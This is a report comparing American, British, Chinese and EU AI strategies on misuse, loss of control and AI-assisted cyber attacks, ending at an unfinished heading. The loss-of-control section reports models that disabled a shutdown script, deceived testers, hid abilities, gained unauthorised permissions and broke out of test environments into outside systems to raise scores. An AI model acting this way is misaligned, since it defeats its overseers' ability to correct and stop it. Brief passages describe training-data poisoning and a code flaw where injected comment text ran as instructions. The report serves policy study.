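# How national AI strategies address misuse and future risks

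## What is a national AI strategy, and how firm are its promises?

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets aims and planned actions for artificial intelligence (AI) across the whole state. These documents have various titles, such as "strategy", "action plan" and "basic plan", but the title does not affect their legal force. Most of their text is about growth, including computing power, skills, research and the use of AI in firms and public services. Governments now also use them to promise protection against people who do harm with AI and readiness for dangers that more capable systems could bring. A strategy does not by itself create offences, give courts anything to enforce or allocate money. To tell whether a government will act, a reader therefore has to look for the orders, laws, budgets and agreements that carry the strategy out.

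Misuse is harm that a person or state causes by deliberately using an AI system, as when a fraudster clones a woman's voice and calls her father to ask for money. Future risks are harms that have not yet occurred at scale but that more capable AI could make possible. For example, most supermarkets might hand their ordering to AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision), and the agents might keep ordering after staff told them to stop. No country has experienced this, but a government can still consider how it would respond. Preparedness means the plans, staff, powers and exercises that are in place before a harm occurs.

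Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the agents built on them. A chatbot that can plan and book a family's holiday may be frontier AI this year and ordinary software in two years, so a rule that lists today's models soon goes out of date. A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, before or after release. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot how to poison someone, wording the question two hundred different ways, and count how often it helps.

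### Strategy, order, statute and voluntary agreement

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) consists of short policy statements, each followed by a list of recommended actions. The three officials who signed its introduction call the contents "policy recommendations". CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, pointed out when the plan came out that its key proposals are only proposals, and that they are limited to the tools available to the federal government.

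An executive order is firmer, because it is a written instruction from the president that federal agencies must follow within existing law. President Trump signed three to go with the plan. In the plan, the White House recommended a Commerce Department programme to gather companies' proposals for exporting American AI. According to CSET, the matching order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to set it up. The other two orders dealt with permits for data centres and political bias in the models that agencies buy. None of the three covered the plan's recommendations on testing advanced models for weapons risks, on AI incidents or on biosecurity. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the sections on testing and incidents, but wrote that the plan's value would depend on later orders and what agencies did.

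The next president can cancel an executive order. Trump cancelled Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, when he returned to office.

A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, can bind companies and private people as well as agencies. A new government can change it only through the legislature. The EU has both a strategy and a statute. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) is a Communication, a policy statement to the other EU institutions that creates no legal duties. In it, the Commission chose to focus on implementation rather than new legislation, according to CADE's *Commission sets out AI Continent Action Plan to scale Europe’s AI capacity*. The duties are in the AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable.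 What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

A bill still before a legislature binds nobody. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still in the House of Lords on 12 October 2026, when the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament how the government meant to meet the growing risks of AI. He said the government was "considering" how to strengthen the bill's regime against AI risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

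Budgets supply the money that strategies leave out. The UK's January 2025 action plan became a firm commitment mainly through such funding. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons noted that the chancellor's spending review later that year put more than £2 billion towards carrying it out.

An official framework is guidance from a public body that companies and regulators can choose to follow. China's main document on AI risk is one such framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe its 2025 version as non-binding and compare it with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. But they expect China to turn its guidance into binding technical standards much faster than the United States does. Guidance can also put informal pressure on companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026),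 called the newest version a yardstick that regulators can measure a company against, even though no law requires the company to meet it.

No law obliges companies to keep their voluntary agreements with governments, but these agreements can still matter a great deal. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, examines some of the most powerful models before their release. Narayan told Parliament that officials had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government to "retain access" for AISI. The minister cited no legal power to demand that access. A law requiring it would have made the negotiation unnecessary, and without one, a developer can presumably end the arrangement.

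### The main documents

Britain has the longest series. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan. The technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, as an adviser, wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, committed the government to all 50 of its recommendations, according to The Digital Insider's *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan*. The October 2026 package is a set of announcements rather than a single strategy. It comprises Narayan's statement; the Cabinet Office's press release of the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026); and HM Treasury's list of investments, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which appeared twelve days later.

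Two Chinese documents bear on misuse and future risks, but neither is a full national AI strategy. China's broad programme for spreading AI through the economy and government is a separate document, the AI+ plan. The first of the two, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), covers only safety. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, drew it up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Versions 1.0 and 2.0 came out in 2024 and 2025, so accounts of China's position that rely on version 2.0 are now a year out of date. The second document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces in full, is addressed to the rest of the world.

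| Document | Issuer | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy | UK government | September 2021 | Policy paper; not binding |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan | UK government, from Matt Clifford's recommendations | January 2025 | Policy commitments; not binding |
| October 2026 package | Cabinet Office and HM Treasury | 12 and 24 October 2026 | Ministerial statement and pre-Budget spending announcement |
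| America's AI Action Plan | White House | July 2025 | Recommendations to federal agencies |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | 14 September 2026 | Official guidance; not binding |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | World AI Conference, hosted by China | 26 July 2025 | Diplomatic appeal; not binding |
| AI Continent Action Plan | European Commission | 9 April 2025 | Commission Communication; not binding |
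| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | July 2024, amended 2026 | Statute; binding in all member states |

Two of these documents now have follow-ups. China's economic planning commission and other departments issued a further plan for international cooperation on 17 July 2026. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), it covers data, computing power, open-source software and training, so it adds to the 2025 appeal more on development than on safety. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) came six months after the AI Continent Action Plan and is also a Communication.

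### Five questions for any promise

A document's legal status is only a rough guide to how firm its promises are, because a non-binding plan can contain a precise commitment and a statute can contain a vague aspiration. The firmness of each promise depends more on whether it specifies who will act, what they will do, by when, with what money, and under what legal power.

A promise in a national AI strategy can be so vague that nobody could show the government had broken it. An invented but typical example is "We will work with partners to build world-class resilience against the misuse of AI." "We" could mean one ministry or the whole country, and "work with partners" could mean anything from creating a new inspectorate to holding a single meeting. The sentence includes no deadline, funding or legal powers.

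All five questions can be answered for a second invented promise: "By 31 March 2028 the Ministry of Health will test every AI system that public hospitals use to prescribe medicines, will spend £12 million on the tests from its 2027 budget, and will use section 9 of the Hospital Safety Act to withdraw any system that fails." On 1 April 2028 a journalist or a member of parliament could ask for the list of systems, the results and the accounts. The five questions measure only how firm a promise is, so this one could still be bad policy. £12 million may be too little, and prescribing may be the wrong place to look.

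Promises in national AI strategies usually specify only some of who will act, what they will do, by when, and with how much money. The White House recommends that CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers. This specifies who acts and what they do, but not a date or a sum, and the phrase "in partnership with" suggests that the testing depends on the developers' consent. HM Treasury is most specific about money. The four items under its security heading total £415 million, including an additional £120 million for AISI, but none has a completion date.

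The Chinese texts are less specific about who will act, by when and with how much money. Under the heading of preventing loss of control (an AI system acting outside human oversight, where people cannot readily stop or correct it), TC260 proposes to "promote" the development of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but does not name a body to do it. The usual subject of sentences in the Global AI Governance Action Plan is "we", meaning all parties everywhere, and its thirteen points contain no deadlines or funding amounts.

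### Why strategies are often vague

Part of the reason is that a strategy doesn't bind anyone outside the government that issues it. Private companies build most frontier models, and a minister can't promise what they will do. The White House openly accepts that one of the most consequential choices in the field, whether to publish a model for anyone to download and modify, is "fundamentally up to the developer". Its plan is therefore limited to encouraging, convening and offering help.

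AI also cuts across departments. Every department with a stake has to agree to the wording, and wording they can all accept is unlikely to commit any one of them to much. For example, one recommendation in the American plan has three lead bodies (the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence) and four more in coordination with them. It asks them to "encourage" the responsible sharing of information about weaknesses in AI systems.

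A ten-year strategy also outlasts most of the ministers who sign it, and they know they can't bind their successors. Starmer launched the January 2025 plan, and Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, found money for it. The official website now files releases from that period, such as the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, under a government that ended in 2026, and another chancellor, John Healey, announced the October package. Broad aims survive a change like this more easily than dated tasks, because a new minister can adopt them without inheriting a missed deadline.

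There is also a reasonable case for leaving detail until later, and the history of the AI Act is the best evidence for it. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by level of risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, reports that the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, the type behind today's chatbots. Had legislators adopted the original proposal, they would have had precise rules that omitted the most important technology, which was about to appear. They have still had to revise the Act. In June 2026 the Parliament voted for simplification measures meant to help companies comply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Act will take full effect only in 2028, seven years after the proposal. TC260 has published three versions of its guidance in three years.

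Drafting detailed rules also requires knowledge that strategy writers lack. The Cabinet Office said it would work out the details of near-miss reporting with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to deliver any measures. A near miss is an event in which an AI system could have caused harm but did not. A hospital or a water company knows which odd events its engineers can notice, and a reporting duty that ignores this would produce either no reports or thousands of useless ones.

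The argument holds only if the later instruments arrive, and the record so far is mixed. China's first framework led within four months to a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and Sheehan and Singer found that some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. In Britain, the 2025 action plan led to the spending review money and then to the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which covers chips and materials. In the United States, the orders that accompanied the plan got its commercial recommendations started faster than those on weapons risks and incidents. Deferral is easier to defend when a government says which instrument will supply the detail and when it is due. The British statement of October 2026 does this only in part. Narayan named the bill and promised to keep Parliament informed during its passage, but did not commit the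 government to putting any AI measure in it.

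## Which misuse and future risks do the strategies name?

The American, British, Chinese and European lists of AI risks all include cyber attacks but otherwise differ a good deal. Loss of control is on every list except the American one. The latest British list leaves out chemical and biological weapons. Only the United States and China list the technology or conduct of rival countries as a danger.

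The American list comes from the White House plan of July 2025, the British one from Narayan's statement of October 2026, and the Chinese one from TC260's framework of September 2026. The EU's is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), which sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the largest and most capable models. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that signing the Code is voluntary, but that companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. The EU list therefore has legal weight, unlike the other three.

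These texts also differ in length and purpose, which matters when one of them omits a risk. Narayan was giving Parliament a short update on new measures, so an omission there is weak evidence that ministers aren't worried about the risk. TC260's framework is a catalogue of nearly fifty pages in Chinese. The table gives the year for any entry that comes from an earlier version of the framework.

| Risk | US: White House plan | UK: Narayan's statement | China: TC260 framework | EU: Code of Practice |
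|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Yes, including attacks on AI systems in critical infrastructure | Yes, on businesses and public institutions | Yes, including attacks that agents start themselves | Yes |
| CBRN weapons | Yes, plus explosives | Not named | Yes (2024 and 2025 versions) | Yes |
| Deepfakes and fraud | Deepfakes, mainly as false evidence in court | Deepfake fraud and fake nude images | Help with crime (2025 version) | Only where they amount to harmful manipulation |
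| Foreign influence | Yes, through adversaries' AI systems | Not named | Disinformation (2025 version) | Only where it amounts to harmful manipulation |
| Adversaries' AI models | Yes, including backdoors | Not named | Foreign export controls; backdoors in chips | Not one of the four risks |
| Loss of control | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jobs and society | Job displacement; political bias in models | Not named | Social structure, environment, culture and ethics; employment (2025 version) | Not one of the four risks |

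### Cyber attacks and weapons

The main American passage is about frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. The White House says they may soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and the development of CBRNE weapons, "as well as novel security vulnerabilities". It does not define the last phrase, but the phrase probably covers vulnerabilities that adversaries' AI systems could bring into the American economy, since one of the recommendations that follow is about these. They include backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider in or change how a system behaves).

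The plan also gives an unusual reason for testing American models, which is mainly to prepare for the dangers of foreign ones. The White House argues that because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in its own models are likely to be a "preview" of what foreign adversaries will have in the near future. On this reasoning, if officials find that an American model can help plan an attack on a power grid, they have learned roughly what a hostile state's model will be able to do later.

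TC260 divides cyber risk into three entries. The first is that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, because anyone can give it instructions in ordinary language. The second is that defences built on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may stop working, and that the uneven development of AI will upset the balance of security in cyberspace. The third is that an agent with a legitimate task could violate the rules, independently form the intention to attack, and break into a system.

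That third risk is not misuse, because nobody intended any harm. Suppose a company's purchasing manager tells an agent to collect suppliers' prices, and the agent breaks into the one website that blocks it. A government that plans only for malicious people would miss this kind of attack. Narayan similarly linked cyber risks with loss of control when he said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might cover "AI cyber and loss of control risks".

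The American plan has a separate passage on biology, where the White House warns that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are one of the four risks in the EU Code. Zhang and colleagues found that the 2024 and 2025 versions of China's framework cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and treat AI as a possible source of the knowledge needed to build them. Narayan mentioned no such weapons and said only that AI "can help those who seek to do us harm".

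### Deception, foreign influence and rivals' technology

The British entries on deception are the most concrete. Narayan told Parliament that people are using deepfakes to defraud others, and nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, to humiliate and blackmail them. The White House also calls malicious deepfakes a risk that many Americans can already see. It notes that President Trump has signed a law against sexual deepfakes made without consent, and warns that someone might use a fabricated recording to win a court case. Its passage on deepfakes does not mention fraud.

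The Chinese and European entries are broader. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) summarised the 2025 version of the Chinese framework, whose wider social risks included disinformation, help with crime and possible weaponisation. The EU Code has a category for harmful manipulation of human behaviour, which depends on the effect on people rather than the medium. A chatbot that persuades thousands of people not to vote could therefore fall under it, even if it produces no fake images. Using a cloned voice to defraud one pensioner probably would not, because the Code deals with very large-scale risks.

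Only the American list includes foreign influence by name, and it links the danger to foreign products. The White House wants CAISI to look for malign influence from the use of adversaries' AI systems in the United States, and to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. A typical case would be an American student who asks a Chinese chatbot about Taiwan and gets Beijing's answer. These passages do not cover foreign agents who use American chatbots to write propaganda.

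The corresponding Chinese concern is supply. TC260 warns that "certain countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips, software and tools. It names no country, but the American plan treats export controls as a protection, recommending new ones on chipmaking equipment and stricter enforcement of those already covering advanced AI chips. Both governments also list backdoors as a risk. The American concern is mainly with foreign AI systems, while the Chinese entry covers chips and computing platforms.

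### Loss of control

The American plan does not use the words "loss of control". In the closest passage, the White House accepts that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict, and recommends a research programme on interpretability (understanding how models reach their outputs), control and robustness. But it presents this unpredictability mainly as a reliability problem that hinders the use of AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, rather than as a risk that people could be unable to stop a system already in use.

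Two other passages could apply to an agent that escapes its operators' control, though neither mentions one. The introduction includes a commitment to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", and a section on incident response covers the failure of AI systems that critical services depend on.

The plan does not name loss of control as a risk, but within five months two states had passed laws that address it, and two senators also proposed a federal bill. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, point to California's Senate Bill 53 and to the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress. California's bill became law in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, it covers models that might evade their developer's control, as well as help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December,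 requires large developers to describe how they check for catastrophic risk from misuse or loss of control.

The idea is older in Britain, but the wording has changed. The National AI Strategy of 2021, published more than a year before ChatGPT's release, already included the long-term risk from unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's whose goals do not match what people want. No such system existed at the time.

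By October 2026, the discussion was about products that people already use. Narayan said that frontier AI agents are increasingly able to act on their own, and that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which they "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Such incidents are smaller than the arrival of an unaligned general intelligence, and much easier to plan for because the agents already exist. For example, if an agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, officials can ask who should disconnect it, who should restore the records and who should phone the patients.

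British ministers have since returned to the larger fear. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. He was concerned that this could leave humans out of the process, and said that countries urgently need an international agreement. In five years, British ministers have gone from discussing a distant possibility to discussing an incident they expect to manage, and then to warning of a danger that may be close.

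TC260 has the most detailed treatment, and its place in the catalogue is revealing. The framework sorts risks into three classes:

- Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself. They include invented answers, biased algorithms, poisoned training data (data that an attacker has altered) and insecure chips.
- Application risks come from the way people use AI. This class now has entries on agents, on "embodied" AI such as robots, and on cyber attacks.
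- Derivative risks are the wider effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

Parts of the loss-of-control problem appear in all three. Among the inherent flaws, TC260 lists models that obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box beside this entry cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 classes the agent that starts its own cyber attack as an application risk. The preface also warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that its speed and direction could exceed what humans can predict and control.

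Much of this detail is recent. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng explained that version 1.0 of the framework focused on the technology and its applications, version 2.0 added derivative risks such as those to employment, and version 3.0 focuses more on agents. Sheehan and Singer had already noticed growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

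CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) contrasts the American debate about whether frontier AI could threaten humanity with the view of most Chinese policymakers, who see AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern. The catalogue fits that view, because it groups a model that refuses instructions with one that invents facts, as defects for engineers to fix. A Chinese official who lists these dangers is therefore not necessarily predicting a catastrophe.

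### Why do the lists differ?

Governments may be listing the harms their countries have already suffered. This explanation fits deception well. Narayan described deepfake fraud, blackmail with fake images and AI-assisted cyber attacks as happening now.

Recent incidents also help to explain the new entries on agents. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses cases in which agents escaped their test environments and breached other systems. One involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and another involved an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Version 3.0 of the Chinese framework and the British statement both appeared in the autumn of 2026, when such cases were recent. But TC260 does not say where the models in its examples came from, and a government can learn from incidents abroad, so the incidents its officials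 have read about may matter more than those the country itself has suffered.

Documented cases don't fully explain which risks the strategies name. The White House describes AI-assisted CBRNE weapons as a possible near-future danger but gives no example of an attack. The British government included unaligned general intelligence in a strategy before anyone had built such a system. Timing doesn't explain why the American plan omits loss of control, either. Most of the agent cases came after the plan, but the EU Code came out in the same month and includes the risk.

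A second possible explanation, that a country's list depends on whether it is home to frontier developers, does not fit the strategies well. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the United States and China as the two main forces in frontier AI, yet the Chinese framework includes loss of control and the White House plan does not. Having frontier developers at home therefore does not consistently make a government more alert to the risk, or lead it to play the risk down to protect its companies. The EU has few frontier developers and also lists the risk. Britain is a mixed case, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

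Whether a country hosts AI developers is a better predictor of whether its strategy names rivals as a risk. Only the two leading countries list each other's technology or trade policy as a danger, presumably because they have the most to lose to each other. Hosting developers may also help explain why California, where several of the largest American developers are based, passed its own law. Four governments are too few to show which explanation is right, and neither explains the American omission.

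The purpose of each document probably explains more. The White House was writing a plan to win what it calls a race for global dominance. Dangers from an adversary support the case for racing, while the danger of losing control of one's own models is a reason for caution. TC260 writes cybersecurity standards, and its job is to list defects. The EU Code had to spell out what "systemic risk" means in an existing law. Narayan was explaining how a cybersecurity bill might change. If this is right, one part of a government can be working on a risk that the government's best-known document omits.

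### Do security-led lists leave out discrimination and jobs?

Critics of these lists object that attacks, weapons and runaway systems draw attention away from the harms that AI does to people in ordinary life. Recruitment software might reject a woman because she took time off work to have children. An insurer might replace half of its claims staff with AI agents. Both are more likely to happen to a given person than a biological attack, though neither is a national security risk. Governments have limited numbers of testers and limited parliamentary time, and critics argue that a list of security risks determines in advance how both will be used.

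Narayan's statement covers neither discrimination nor jobs. In its plan, the White House recommends removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It does raise a concern about political bias, and recommends that federal agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

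The American plan says a good deal about labour but very little about discrimination, so critics are wrong to treat the two as one neglected group. The White House insists that AI will complement workers' jobs and not replace them, but it also prepares for job losses. It recommends a research hub in the Department of Labor to study how AI affects work and to plan for a range of outcomes, and it wants money to rapidly retrain people who lose their jobs to AI.

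The usual reply is that a security list is only one part of a government's policy, and that other laws deal with everyday harms. This is a fair description of both the EU and China. The EU's AI Act has rules for models with systemic risk and separate rules for high-risk systems, which depend on the area where a system is used, such as recruitment (Zhang et al.). In China, rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to avoid discrimination, and a national standard from 2025 includes discrimination among 31 categories of risk. There is also a practical case for this division, because testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent takes secret knowledge that an equality regulator does not have, and weapons specialists know little about hiring.

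But that reply depends on the other rules being in place. The AI Risk Management Framework is general guidance, so a reader would expect it to cover discrimination if the security lists do not. Removing discrimination from the framework too is a choice about discrimination itself, which the division of labour does not justify. The evidence is thinner for Britain. A short statement about cyber defence and incidents would have left out employment policy in any case, and Narayan described a wider programme under a taskforce that reports to the prime minister. The lists alone are not enough to show that security crowded out other concerns. A critic would need evidence that staff, money or legal attention had moved from those concerns to security.

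Some documents list both kinds of harm together. TC260 lists biased algorithms a page after models that refuse instructions. In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, three civil-society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, called for limits on recursive self-improvement. These groups are among those most worried about AI escaping human control, but their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) names systematic human rights violations and the large-scale manipulation of people, including children, alongside threats to national and international security.

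An official with ten inspectors cannot give every risk on a long list the same attention. TC260 deals with this by grading risks according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Under such a scheme, biased recruitment software could rank high because thousands of employers use it, or low because it is a simple program. A job applicant's chance of getting help depends on that ranking and on whether a regulator is responsible for acting on it.

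## What do governments promise against AI-assisted cyber attacks?

Many cyber attacks exploit a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended, such as reading other patients' files through a hospital's booking page. Frontier models are good at spotting vulnerabilities in code. In June 2026 Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the government was using these models to find vulnerabilities that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find, as Witts (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*. Criminals can run the same search, so whether a vulnerability is exploited depends on who finds it first and how quickly the owner fixes it.

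Fixing a software flaw often takes longer than exploiting it. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security firm Mandiant reported in March that patches, the updates that remove a flaw, came an average of seven days after such attack code.

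Safeguards on commercial models give defenders only a little extra time. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, and AISI found that the best one it tested was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. For open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### The American plan's three measures

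In its 2025 plan, the White House recommended that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lead a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Several American industries already have such centres, which let a bank, for example, warn its competitors about a new type of attack within hours of noticing it. The AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector.

The US government's AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center probably does not exist yet. In February 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo was going around the departments. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, told reporters that there was no timeline. Seven months later, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), Wiley Rein's guide to the new sharing schemes open to companies, did not mention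 the centre. A separate, private centre with the same name opened in October 2025, as announced in EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

The White House also asked DHS to issue guidance for the whole private sector on fixing weaknesses in AI systems themselves and responding to attacks on them. For example, an attacker might slip false records into the data a bank uses to train its fraud detector, so that the detector learns to ignore a certain kind of theft. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies abroad published principles for using AI safely in industrial control systems, but these cover only part of the guidance the White House recommended.

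The third recommendation was that federal agencies use existing channels to tell companies about AI vulnerabilities the agencies already know of. The government has since built a new channel, but mainly to handle the large number of flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. The new channel clearly covers a bug that a model finds in a web browser, but it is less clear whether it covers a trick for making a bank's chatbot reveal account details.

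### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

The new channel comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Besides a voluntary scheme for government access to new models, the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has these cyber-defence provisions:

- Within 30 days, the Secretary of War and the committee responsible for national security systems had to make the defence of their systems a priority.
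- Within 30 days, CISA had to issue binding directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian agencies, expand AI-enabled defensive tools, and help states, local authorities and infrastructure operators get access to such tools.
- Within 30 days, the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, who take part voluntarily.
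- Within 30 days, the White House budget office had to determine whether existing grant programmes could pay for work on AI vulnerability detection.
- Within 60 days, the government's personnel office had to widen a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.
- The Attorney General must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This provision has no deadline.

At least two of these tasks quickly produced results. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, CISA issued a binding directive that encourages civilian agencies to fix flaws in order of demonstrable risk. The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July, about two weeks after its deadline.

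Gold Eagle takes in vulnerability reports through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where software removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center can then contact the maker of the affected product, who writes the patch. The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers.

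Several specialists who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch were sceptical. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months for review. She also warned that a single store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the firm Corridor, thought the government did not need to step in because companies were already doing the work. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have started similar projects.

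The best justification for Gold Eagle is that intelligence agencies know more than these projects do about which systems hostile states want to sabotage, so they can tell a software maker which of its many flaws to fix first. Moussouris accepted that a well-run clearinghouse would be valuable, but urged the Treasury to establish a baseline now, since otherwise nobody will know whether it helped.

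The specialists also objected to putting the Treasury in charge. Part of the reason for this choice is that large banks were among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. But Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities, and the agency has lost many staff under Trump. Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to take part in policy discussions about AI. CISA helps run Gold Eagle but is not on the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

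Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate before sharing information. A power company that describes a weakness to officials and competitors may give a regulator or a plaintiff evidence against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared such information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the Wiley Rein lawyers advised companies to seek other protection, such as contract terms, in case it lapsed. DHS has also replaced the council where government and industry discussed threats. The new council lacks the old one's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

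### The British pilots

The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a first pilot on the government's own code, which lasted a month and covered nine government organisations. Officials held weekly sessions in which teams used frontier models to search code that departments had already published. Because this code was public and had passed earlier checks, they could share it with AI companies with little further review.

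Each team built its own method. One used a chain of six AI agents, each checking and challenging the work of the one before, and then a person checked every line. In one case, an agent downgraded a flaw after finding that a backup mechanism was in place. Another team ran ordinary scanning software first and gave the results to a model as leads.

The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. That is about £32 per finding, excluding staff time, which probably cost more. One flaw affected a key digital service. Anyone on the internet could have posted a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and the system that processed the change would have run any instructions in the comment. An attacker could have used this to steal access keys and tamper with the code. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign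 that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

Narayan reported to Parliament on 12 October 2026 that two pilots had together used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in software across 18 departments. The vulnerabilities were in 548 code repositories, each of which stores the files for one piece of software. If the total includes the 407 findings from the first pilot, the second added 945.

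The average is a poor measure of the danger, because one repository might have had forty trivial errors and another a single mistake that exposed everybody's tax records. Narayan did not break the total down by severity or give the number of false alarms. The number of false alarms matters because the Cabinet Office press release of the same day called the flaws "potential" vulnerabilities. The word "addressed" is also imprecise, because some of the findings in the first pilot were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had protected in other ways.

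The most important missing figure is the number of flaws that remain. The government has not published how many repositories the 18 departments own, or what a second search of the same 548 would find. It also hasn't compared the models with ordinary scanners on the same code, although the first pilot's organisers reported that the models could follow a flaw from one service into another, which ordinary scanners cannot do. The pilots are therefore good evidence that the method finds serious flaws cheaply, but weak evidence of how safe British government systems now are.

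Because of these results, Narayan announced an "urgent extension" of the programme, which will continue to work on the highest-risk systems. The organisers of the first pilot had found that AI finds possible flaws much faster than people can check them, so a larger programme will need more reviewers as well as more computing power.

### The National Cyber Action Plan

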